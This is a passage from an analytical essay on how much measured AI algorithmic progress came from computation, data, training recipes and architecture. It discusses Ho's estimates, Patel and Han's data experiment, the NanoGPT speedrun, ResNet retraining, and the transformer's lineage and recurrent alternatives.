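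Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho's study. When the true rate of progress was 45 per cent a year, the method gave 93 per cent with a correlation of −0.5 between algorithmic quality and data, and 16.5 per cent with a correlation of +0.5. There is some evidence that the correlation is negative. In controlled experiments with a fixed algorithm, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference implies that they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. A rate nine times lower would turn a 22,000-fold gain over nine years into a threefold gain. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

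Gundlach and colleagues avoid this bias in their experiments because they assigned the budgets themselves. But they justify their extrapolation partly by noting that it explains most of Ho's total, and that agreement gives it little support if Ho's total is wrong.

### Growing budgets in place of new inventions

If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, measured efficiency can improve every year without anyone inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. They calculate that at this rate, a modern mixture-of-experts transformer that changed only in its training budget would appear to improve by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM. Steady measured gains could therefore come from growing budgets applied to one or two ideas.

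The apparent rate of improvement then depends on the baseline. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same sequence of models has a constant gain of 2 and improves by 0 per cent a year. Both rates are correct, but only the second measures improvement from one year's algorithm to the next. Someone who keeps using the LSTM as a baseline could report rapid progress long after algorithms had stopped improving.

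The estimated efficiency gain also depends on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed to reach 60 per cent accuracy on images halved every 7.7 months, while the computation needed to reach 88 per cent halved every 0.67 months.

All this supports the rival theory that progress came mainly from computing power. So does *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), who analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over that period, improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in computation, while the computation used to train the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance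 at the frontier to computation.

Algorithms mattered more for smaller models. Among major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. After allowing for the developer and the release date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as models near the bottom. That is ample variation for selection to act on, even if the record scores come mostly from spending.

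But the statistical model behind these figures assumes that computation has the same effect on every model, so it counts any algorithmic gain that grows with the budget as a gain from computation. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, there is no neutral way to divide the credit between algorithms and computation. The early transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in their small experiments and, by their extrapolation, about 1,300 times as efficient at 2023 budgets. Most of that advantage required both the transformer and larger budgets. Larger budgets would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would itself have been a useful but modest improvement had budgets stayed small.

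*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. If $A$ is the quality of algorithms and $T$ is the amount of training computation, suppose that capability is

$$\min(A,T)\times T.$$

With $T$ fixed at 10, raising $A$ from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, and raising $A$ further does nothing. Beyond that point, better algorithms help only if computation also increases. The real relationship is presumably less rigid, and computation has so far kept increasing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

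In terms of cultural evolution, growing compute budgets change the environment. They favour architectures that use large amounts of computation well, even if those architectures have little advantage in small-scale tests. Gundlach and colleagues add that such an architecture might do worse than its rivals on a small budget, which makes it riskier still to choose algorithms by testing them on small models.

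Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out some benefits of small changes. Gundlach and colleagues point out that normalisation and step-size schedules can make training more stable even when they save little computation. FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. A change that prevents nine out of ten training runs from failing would have a gain of 1 if a successful run still needed as much computation as before. The measure therefore undercounts the kind of invention that Kaznatcheev and Kording call a deconstraint.

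In 2026 Anson Ho reassessed the evidence in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. He called Whitfill's criticism of his earlier paper potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought the computation needed for a given capability was probably falling about tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, when the training that follows a model's initial training on text was included. A tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho did not think the two algorithms looked different enough to explain such a large gain.

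Ho concluded that much of the measured progress could come from a handful of scale-dependent changes, though he called this "heroically extrapolating" and was discussing an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues. He also pointed out that such changes cannot explain why models had improved over the previous year, when training computation grew little. He thought better data was the more likely reason.

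## How much came from data and training practice?

Ho's suspicion about data is hard to check with published models, because a new model usually comes with new data, a new architecture and a new training recipe. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han published an experiment that separated the effect of data from the effects of the other changes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published method for building a language model and one public collection of text. They then trained models from scratch using different combinations of method and text, such as the 2019 model on the 2025 text.

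The models compared range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. Each model specifies both an architecture and a training recipe, so "model improvements" include new activation functions and position encodings as well as better optimisers, schedules and starting weights. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole internet. By 2025, the makers of such datasets were filtering them with classifiers that predict which documents will improve a language model trained on them.

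Some text is easier to predict than other text, so Patel and Han couldn't compare prediction errors across collections. Instead they used OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. They trained models at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP and looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text at each. At the largest budget, the newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer models gave 3.7.

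### Why the two gains do not multiply

If the gains were independent, someone who switched to both the newest data and the newest model would need about 44 times less computation. Patel and Han also compared the 2019 pair with the 2025 pair directly, and found a joint gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Over six years that comes to

$$1.57^6 \approx 15, \qquad \text{against} \qquad 12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44.$$

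Their error range for the yearly figure, 1.49 to 1.65, corresponds to a total between 11 and 20.

This looks odd, because they also report that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. They trained all 49 pairings once each with $3.16\times10^{18}$ FLOP and fitted a simple sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{average} + \text{model effect} + \text{data effect}.$$

It explained 88 per cent of the variance in the scores.

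But that result is about test points, and the amount of computation needed to gain a point can change along the curve. Suppose the old pair scores 20 points with 1 unit of computation, 40 with 10 and 50 with 100. With a change that adds 10 points at every budget, 10 units are enough to reach 50, a tenfold gain. Two such changes add 20 points, so the old pair needs to score only 30, which takes about 3 units. The joint gain is then about 32-fold, rather than the 100-fold from multiplying the two separate gains, even though the points add up exactly.

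A high percentage of explained variance can also hide an interaction. If the old pair scores 0, the new model alone 2, the new data alone 6 and both together 7, the new model adds 2 points with the old data but only 1 with the new. Adding separate effects for model and data still explains over 99 per cent of the variance in those four scores. Patel and Han do not say why their joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, and with one run per pairing, their grid can't separate a weak interaction from noise.

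Because of the shortfall, the split of credit between data and models depends on which is switched first. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, switching the data first gives a 12-fold gain and leaves about 1.25-fold for the models, while switching the models first gives 3.7-fold and leaves about fourfold for the data. On a logarithmic scale, the data's share of the joint gain is 92 per cent in the first order and 52 per cent in the second. Data accounts for more of the gain either way, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 makes its lead look more definite than it is.

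Patel and Han are cautious about extending their findings to larger models. Junk in the training text harms a small model because it has little capacity, but a large model may benefit from almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of large models would have to repeat it many times, which can be worse than using more text of lower average quality. The experiment covers only the initial training on text, and Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the past two years to reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards.

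They also think compute-equivalent gain misses the main value of model research, which was making large amounts of computation usable at all. Longer runs on more chips can exhaust memory or become unstable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example from attention. The original transformer could process long texts in principle, but its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. A 2019 change made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later versions recovered most of the loss. In a test with short texts, the 2019 change would have seemed to make the model worse. Patel and Han limited every run to 2,048 tokens at a time, so their 3.7-fold gain includes very little of this benefit.

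### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Beren Millidge (2025) had proposed a very similar experiment a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and had bet that the datasets would account for most of the gain. Forecasters usually divide progress into computation and everything else, and call everything else algorithmic. Millidge objects that this credits researchers' ideas with gains that came from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which he describes as practically identical to Meta's older Llama 2 in architecture and training setup but vastly better. He attributes nearly all the difference to a larger training dataset that was much closer to the skills people test.

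Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have raised it to pass one exam. He acknowledges that he offers no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes".

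Patel and Han's result supports him at small scale, but they didn't test the kinds of data he has most in mind, expert-written text and synthetic data (text written by other models). Most of their collections are selections from the same scrape of the web, Common Crawl. Synthetic data can save a great deal of computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the language model BERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with 3 per cent of the computation. That figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT, so part of the saving is computation that somebody else has already done.

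Whether Beren Millidge is right depends on how one measures progress. A commenter on his LessWrong post noted that Ho's 22,000-fold estimate is based on prediction error, which better training data may affect much less than it affects test scores. A co-author of the study by Gundlach and colleagues agreed that there is no simple conversion between the two measures, and said that their results should not be taken to show that data accounts for the remainder. Training on data chosen to resemble exam questions can raise exam scores a great deal without helping a model predict Wikipedia text.

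In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach suggests that much of the apparent progress in data was really progress in training practice. The researcher Andrej Karpathy used the filtered collection FineWeb-Edu to match the smallest GPT-2 on a common-sense test with a tenth as much training text. But OpenAI had probably shown GPT-2 the same text many times and trained it on too much text for its size. Gundlach suspects that higher-quality data alone reduced the amount of text needed only two- to fourfold, and that the rest of the reduction came from using data better.

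This objection is weaker against Patel and Han, because they rebalanced model size and amount of text for every pairing. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, $10^{19}$ FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, the oldest collection, has 9 billion tokens, enough to train that model without repeating text. Their twelvefold gain must therefore come mostly from the choice of training documents.

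Which data is better may still depend on the test. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources including research papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English prose, and legal opinions and code help little with those. A coding test would presumably rank the two datasets differently.

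A large contribution from data is awkward for Kaznatcheev and Kording's account, in which the evolving population consists of algorithms. If the same text improves almost any model, some of the credit they give to the history of designs belongs to the text. But people also had to find out which text to keep. Patel and Han relay a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many of the improvements look like things one could find by training on different selections of data and seeing which does best. When others reuse a filter found this way, they inherit a record of what worked, even though it reaches the model through the training set. This makes the account's two channels, training data and the inherited record of what worked, hard to separate, and nobody has traced how filters descend from one another.

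### Old image networks with new training

Training practice is easier to isolate in image recognition, where researchers have retrained an old architecture and changed only the training recipe. ResNet-50 originally got 75.3 per cent of test images right on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) lists later recipes for the same network, which scored 76.1, 77.0, 78.4 and 79.5 per cent. The paper's own best recipe reached 80.4 per cent.

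That recipe combined ideas from many papers. It blends pairs of training images, distorts them at random, switches off parts of the network during training, and uses a smoother step-size schedule and a different optimiser. Wightman and colleagues added their own scoring rule, which treats both objects in a blended image as present instead of training the network to divide its confidence between them.

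The best recipe also passes over the data 600 times, compared with 90 for the original, so some of the gain comes from extra computation. The recipe that uses the least computation makes 100 passes over smaller images. It needs a little over half the original's computation and still reaches 78.1 per cent, so better practice alone supplied at least 2.8 of the 5.1 points.

By 2021 many researchers thought that vision transformers had overtaken convolutional networks such as ResNet. DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size as ResNet-50, had a published score of 79.8 per cent, 3.7 points above the usual ResNet-50 figure of 76.1. Wightman and colleagues developed a recipe for each network, both with 300 passes, and then swapped them:

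| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When ResNet-50 and DeiT-S were trained with the same recipe, the network it suited scored higher. When each used the recipe that suited it, DeiT-S led by half a point, so most of the published gap came from training. On a newer set of test images, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with ResNet-50's. The recipe that raised ResNet-50 to 80.4 per cent also lowered a larger vision transformer from 81.8 to 80.4.

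Such reversals are evidence against the idea that architecture and training contribute separate, additive amounts. Patel and Han's experiment can't show these reversals because it treats each year's architecture and recipe as a single package.

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) changed the architecture as well as the training recipe. Their target was Swin-T, a vision transformer that scored 81.3 per cent. Training ResNet-50 with a recipe like those used for vision transformers raised its score from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent, which closed about half the gap before they changed the network. They then copied design choices from Swin one at a time, leaving out attention. The largest single step, using a convolution that needs less computation in a wider network, added 1.0 point. Using fewer activation functions added 0.7, and several other steps added 0.1 or nothing. The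 final network, ConvNeXt, scored 82.0 per cent.

Liu and colleagues would have rejected two of the steps if they had kept only changes that helped on their own. Moving one layer to an earlier position lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, and larger filters then restored it with less computation than before. Another change made training collapse until they added normalisation layers. They made both changes because they had a working model to imitate, which is a very deliberate kind of inheritance.

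ConvNeXt kept up with Swin at larger scale. After training on about 14 million images, its second-largest version reached 87.5 per cent, compared with 87.3 for the matching Swin. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied all of its parts in convolutional networks over the previous decade, "separately, but not collectively", which makes it a good example of progress by recombination. The result is also a reason for caution about retraining old designs, because the training recipe had been developed around transformers. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, ConvNeXt beat ResNet-50 with Adam but lost to it with SGD.

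### A race to train GPT-2

The most complete public history of improvements in training practice comes from Keller Jordan's repository *modded-nanogpt*, which hosts a contest to train a network as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The network must reach a validation error of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text. That target matches Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. His code took 45 minutes to reach it in May 2024, and the next record was 31.4 minutes.

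By January 2025 the time was down to about 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It hardly changed again until July, when a new run of improvements began. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. Training then took 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. In June Wang (2026) reported that a group called Recursive had used AI to help lower the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than Karpathy's code.

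The first 20 records, up to January 2025, account for roughly four-fifths of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Each made training about 15 per cent faster on average, compared with about 1.3 per cent for each of the following 57. If every record had contributed equally, each would have cut the time by a little under 5 per cent.

METR classified every record by where its idea came from, with help from Claude:

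| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6× | 14% |

Ideas that METR judged shallow or moderate produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold gain. For instance, one contributor made training 30 per cent faster by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool for computing attention. Using the tool did not require the great skill that went into building it. The deeper ideas, including Muon, which began in this contest, together produced only about 1.5-fold. Muon's later use in much larger models suggests that it is more important than its effect on training time in the contest indicates.

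The speed-up is much larger than Patel and Han's 3.7-fold gain from models, although the contest holds the data fixed and its starting point used a similar amount of computation. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of it came from needing fewer operations, so faster software can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that contestants tuned everything to one small model, one dataset and one target, while Patel and Han used recipes that developers had published for general use. Jordan has said that some of the contest's tricks probably won't work in larger models. Better training practice can therefore produce a gain far larger than 3.7-fold on a particular task, but the whole 31-fold gain is unlikely to carry over to another.

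### What one record took

The Decoder reported that METR later estimated the human effort at roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold improvement METR counted after 82 steps would have taken about 5,600 hours. METR calls its estimate very uncertain.

*modded nanoGPT WR*, by a student who writes as djdumpling (2026), describes how a group at Yale took 0.6 seconds off the record in May 2026. They tried a couple of dozen ideas from recent papers, conversations with language models and the leaderboard of another contest. They eliminated about a third after a single run each. They ran the rest eight times each, because chance differences between runs were as large as many of the effects they were looking for.

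Several new optimisers failed because they rely on averages that build up slowly, and the training run lasts only about 1,500 steps. Changing the length of the training texts partway through the run saved time at each step, but it forced the software to recompile, which took more time than the change saved. Some changes failed because the existing code already did the same job in another way.

The idea that worked corrects the output of attention. When the network processes a word, attention gathers information from the text, and some of what it gathers is information about the word itself, which the network already has. The correction removes part of that:

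$$y \leftarrow y - \tanh(\alpha)\,\langle y, \hat v\rangle\,\hat v.$$

Here $y$ is the output of attention, $\hat v$ is the direction that represents the word's own information, and $\langle y, \hat v\rangle$ measures how much of $y$ lies in that direction. The number $\alpha$ starts at zero, where tanh is also zero, so at first nothing changes. Training then chooses how much to remove. (ReLU may have displaced tanh as an activation function, but tanh survives here in a different role.)

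The group started with a correction from a paper that used a fixed strength. It removed everything in three of the deepest layers and narrowly missed the target error. Making the strength learnable helped. The group expected the correction to help most in deep layers, but the learned strengths showed no such pattern, so they applied it to more layers. This lowered the error enough for them to stop training 30 steps sooner. In all, they changed about 15 lines of code.

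djdumpling's explanation is that a replacement has to beat a part that skilled people have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. If that is generally true, a design that many people improve in turn will tend to accumulate parts and rarely lose them, whether or not the old parts are still the best available.

### Does this count as evolution?

In some ways the contest fits Kaznatcheev and Kording's account better than anything else in deep learning. Contributors inherit the current record's code, change it, and keep the change only if it measurably helps. They also copy from each other. In one post, reproduced on Backlist, Jordan credits an improvement to settings transferred from two other people's entries. Other projects use changes from the contest too. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying in January 2026 that many recent improvements to nanochat,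 his training code, originated there. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* applies the contest's format to models for tables of data, with an 81-fold speed-up so far.

But the rules guarantee part of this. A list of records can only improve and omits the failures, so steady accumulation on the list is not a finding. There is also only one current record at a time, and although contributors keep their own branches, slower versions don't last long. This makes the contest more like improving a single design, never accepting a slower version, than like a population that maintains several designs.

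The rules also favour small changes. Everyone trains roughly the same size of model to the same error, so the contest can't reveal the advantage of an architecture that helps only with much more computation. Gundlach found no clear case of such a change in the contest. In a parallel version with a larger model, he found that the vast majority of records were only modest improvements, which he takes as support for his view that a few great algorithms matter most. He also estimates that progress at this scale has been about 1.6-fold a year, based on spreading the speed-up over the seven years since GPT-2. That is reasonable given how many of the ideas predate the contest.

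The imported ideas are the biggest problem for an evolutionary reading. More than half the speed-up came from contributors who brought Karpathy's deliberately simple code up to date with published research. Their work shows that good practices spread quickly when everyone can see a reliable score, but not how those practices arose or whether they had spread through the literature because they worked.

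Ordinary engineering would also produce a long list of useful changes. If engineers knew in advance which 80 parts of a factory were slow and fixed them one by one, output would rise in 80 small steps without selection. The Yale group's failures are therefore better evidence for evolution than the length of the list. The group had a reason for each idea, but most of the ideas failed, and the successful one worked in places where the group had not expected it to. AI agents also needed many trials. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they used about 10,000 runs to lower the best human result in a related contest for optimisers by 2 per cent, from 2,990 training steps to 2,930.

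## Was the transformer one invention or an accumulation of many?

People who compete to speed up a fixed design will tend to produce a long list of small improvements. The transformer is the best candidate for a counterexample to gradual accumulation, because it looks like one invention that changed the whole field. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage over the LSTM at 352-fold for 2023 budgets. That estimate compares two complete networks, so it doesn't show how much of the transformer was new or whether the field could have managed without it.

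### Old parts and new ones

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the transformer for translation. The leading translation systems of the time had an encoder, which converted the source sentence into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which used those numbers to produce the translation one token at a time. Both were usually recurrent networks such as LSTMs, which read a sentence in order. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had added attention, so that the decoder could draw on any word of the source. The transformer kept this arrangement, and many of its other parts also came from recent papers:

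| Inherited part | What it does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between encoder and decoder | lets the decoder consult any source word | Bahdanau and others, 2014 |
| Adam | sets a step size for each weight | Kingma and Ba, 2014 |
| Dropout | switches off random units in training | Srivastava and others, 2014 |
| Subword tokens | split rare words into common pieces | Sennrich and others, 2015 |
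| Residual connections | let signals bypass a layer | He and others, 2015 |
| Label smoothing | discourages overconfident predictions | Szegedy and others, 2015 |
| Layer normalisation | rescales the numbers inside a layer | Ba and others, 2016 |
| Shared input and output weights | save parameters | Press and Wolf, 2016 |

All eight papers date from the three years before the transformer. Some members of the transformer team also brought ideas from their own earlier work. Jakob Uszkoreit, who proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, had co-written a 2016 paper on a model that used attention without recurrence. Łukasz Kaiser had worked on the Extended Neural GPU, a network that processed all positions at once.

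The main novelty was to drop recurrence altogether and let the words of a sentence exchange information only through attention. Each position produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a position's query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights. For all positions together, this is

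$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, softmax produces the weights, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. An LSTM needs 50 consecutive steps to read 50 words, and information from the first word must survive all of them to reach the last. Self-attention connects every pair of words in one step. In exchange, it has to make 2,500 comparisons for 50 words and 25 million for 5,000.

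Other people had already used self-attention, mostly alongside recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues believed that theirs was the first model of its kind to rely on it entirely. They also added three smaller ideas, all proposed by Noam Shazeer. Multi-head attention runs eight small attention operations in parallel instead of one large one. Sinusoidal position encoding marks word order with waves of different lengths. Scaled dot-product attention divides the dot product of each query and key by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each. The reason for this scaling is a calculation like the one behind Glorot and Bengio's starting weights. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key with 64 entries each has a variance of 64, and dividing it by 8 brings the variance back to 1.

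Trial and error mattered too. According to the paper's contributions note, Niki Parmar designed and tested "countless model variants", but the failed ones are missing from the published record.

### What the ablations tested

The team varied a base model and measured its English-to-German translations in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations:

| Change to the base model | BLEU |
|---|---|
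| None | 25.8 |
| One attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 heads instead of 8 | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| Learned positions instead of sinusoids | 25.7 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| No label smoothing | 25.3 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 |

Removing dropout, an inherited part, lowered the score by 1.2 points, more than the 0.9 points lost by cutting eight attention heads to one. The new position encoding made almost no difference. But Vaswani and colleagues did not run the most important tests. They did not remove residual connections or layer normalisation, replace Adam, or replace self-attention with a recurrent layer while keeping everything else the same. The evidence for their central idea comes from comparisons with other complete systems, which differed from the transformer in many ways.

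The large transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, about two points above the best earlier result, which came from several models working together. The transformer's first advantage was that it took less computation to train. The base model scored 27.3 on German with roughly a third of the computation of ConvS2S, a strong rival. On English-to-French, it scored 38.1, below ConvS2S's 40.5, but used about 45 times less computation.

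### Would someone else have invented it?

Several groups were trying to remove recurrence around the same time, because it left parallel hardware partly idle. The Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S all used convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions and can process a whole sentence at once. In these networks, the number of steps between two words grows with the distance between them, proportionally in ConvS2S and more slowly in ByteNet. ConvS2S appeared a month before the transformer.

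The transformer also has a much older relative. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weight programmers, in which one network learns to write into the weights of another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without the softmax amounts to

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = M_t q_t.$$

In linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention, the network adds the product of a value $v_t$ and a key $k_t$ to a table of numbers, $M$, at each token $t$, and reads the table with a query $q_t$. Apart from normalisation, this is the fast-weight scheme from the 1990s. The equivalence does not hold for the softmax attention of 2017. Vaswani and colleagues did not cite the fast-weight papers, and Schlag and colleagues themselves credit self-attention to work from 2016 and 2017.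 So the resemblance alone does not show that the transformer descended from the fast-weight scheme.

The case that the transformer was inevitable is weaker than the case for calculus, which Newton and Leibniz discovered independently. The groups of 2016 and 2017 were hardly independent, since they read the same papers, used similar chips and in some cases shared members. Because they were all working on the same bottleneck, someone would probably have produced a good parallel translation network within a year or two, but it might not have used self-attention throughout or scaled as well as the transformer. ConvS2S was a close competitor in translation, but we can infer little from it about what a convolutional GPT-3 would have been like.

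The fast-weight papers are evidence against inevitability in another sense, because similar mathematics was in print for about 25 years without leading to anything like a modern language model. It may not have been useful without residual connections, Adam and suitable chips (the hardware lottery). People also overestimate the number of near misses in hindsight, because they search the archives for precursors of successful inventions and rarely for those of failures.

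### What the descendants kept

GPT-2 appeared two years after the transformer and kept only the decoder. Developers have since replaced many of its other parts:

| | Transformer, 2017 | GPT-2, 2019 | Common in open models, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | encoder and decoder | decoder | decoder |
| Activation | ReLU | GELU | SwiGLU |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation after each block | layer normalisation before each block | RMSNorm, a simpler version, usually before each block |
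| Word order | sinusoids | learned positions | rotary encoding, sometimes none |
| Attention over the whole text | every layer | every layer | often a minority of layers |

The basic rhythm survives. One block moves information between positions, the next processes each position separately, and a residual connection bypasses each block.

The last row is the biggest departure. With attention, a model that writes text has to store the keys and values of every token it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the memory needed for one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of about 32,000 tokens. Ordinary attention needs 512 megabytes. Sharing keys and values within groups of heads cuts this to 128, and also looking back only 4,096 tokens cuts it to 16. A modern recurrent layer needs about 1 megabyte, however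 long the text is.

According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 all keep full attention in only a minority of layers and use a short window or a recurrent method in the rest. The proportions spread by copying, sometimes for reasons unrelated to performance. For example, *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes models with three recurrent layers for each attention layer, a ratio taken from an earlier model, Kimi Linear. The stated purpose was to hold everything constant except the recurrent layer under test. This is good experimental practice, but it makes the ratio more common without new evidence that it is the best one.

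### Can a recurrent network do the same job?

The new recurrent layers have three separate ancestries, and they have arrived at nearly the same formula:

$$M_t = f_t M_{t-1} + i_t\, v_t k_t^\top.$$

The number $f_t$ controls how much of the old memory the network keeps, and $i_t$ controls how strongly it writes the new information. Setting both to 1 gives the fast-weight rule. In xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, they come from the LSTM's forget and input gates. In Mamba-2, they come from state-space models, which engineers use to describe systems that change over time. In the original LSTM, each gate depended on the previous output, so every step had to wait for the one before it. Here the gates depend only on the current input, so a chip can process many steps at once during training.

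In *xLSTM 7B*, Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM on 2.3 trillion tokens. Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, was on the team. The model averaged 0.260 on six benchmarks, compared with 0.241 for Llama 2 and 0.379 for Qwen2.5, both transformers of about the same size. The most informative comparison is probably with DCLM-7B, a transformer trained on much the same text, which scored 0.282.

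A larger study, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to recurrent networks. It trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At every budget compared, up to $8.5\times10^{22}$ FLOP, the best xLSTM had a lower prediction error than the best transformer modelled on Llama 2. The recurrent layers needed less computation, which left more for a larger network. However, Beck and colleagues developed xLSTM, and they trained both architectures with a recipe adapted from their own 7-billion-parameter model. The experiments with ResNet-50 and DeiT-S showed how much a borrowed recipe can distort such a comparison. Beck and colleagues also used texts of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention requires a fairly large amount of computation, and did not test whether lower error led to better answers.

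Even so, the result suggests that the 352-fold estimate may overstate what the field would have lost without the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the performance of a plain LSTM to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, and the xLSTM runs went beyond that budget without falling behind. Poor scaling may therefore be specific to the plain LSTM and not a property of recurrent networks in general. Gundlach and colleagues excluded xLSTM because they wanted a network that people could have built in 2012. That baseline is right for measuring how far the field moved, but it leaves out any progress that researchers would have made on recurrent networks without the transformer. If they had made those networks 100 times as efficient by 2023, the transformer would have added only about a 3.5-fold gain.

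### Where attention is hard to replace

Low prediction error can hide a weakness in memory. A recurrent network has to store information about all its earlier input in a table of fixed size. Schlag and colleagues point out that a table with keys of 128 numbers can hold at most 128 associations without interference, while a document may contain thousands of tokens.

In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several architectures with up to 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the best version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6 per cent on common language tests, and the transformer averaged 55.4. But on one test of extracting facts from documents, the transformer scored 58.4 and Mamba-3 only 29.3. A hybrid with one attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers scored 65.9. Lahoti and colleagues expect people to use recurrent layers like Mamba-3's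 mainly in hybrids.

A better way of writing to memory helps somewhat. Suppose the table holds the value 3 under a key and the network must store 5 there. The fast-weight rule adds the two and leaves 8. Schlag and colleagues suggested looking up the old value first and adding only the difference, which leaves 5. They took this "delta rule" from a 1960 paper by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. Other researchers combined it with a forgetting factor to make Gated DeltaNet, and the developers of Qwen3.5 and several other large models adopted versions of it.

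Merrill and colleagues ran the most careful large test of a hybrid. They took Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and replaced the three-quarters of its attention layers that covered only a short window of preceding text with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same error on web text with 35 per cent fewer. These savings correspond to compute-equivalent gains of about 2.0 and 1.5. After initial training, the hybrid was better at mathematics but about 2.5 points worse at code, a deficit that disappeared with further training.

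In smaller runs, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, the scaling exponents of the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the fitted curves predict an error of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the uncertainty range includes zero difference. By this measure, replacing most of the attention layers is another moderate improvement, about as large as switching to a better optimiser.

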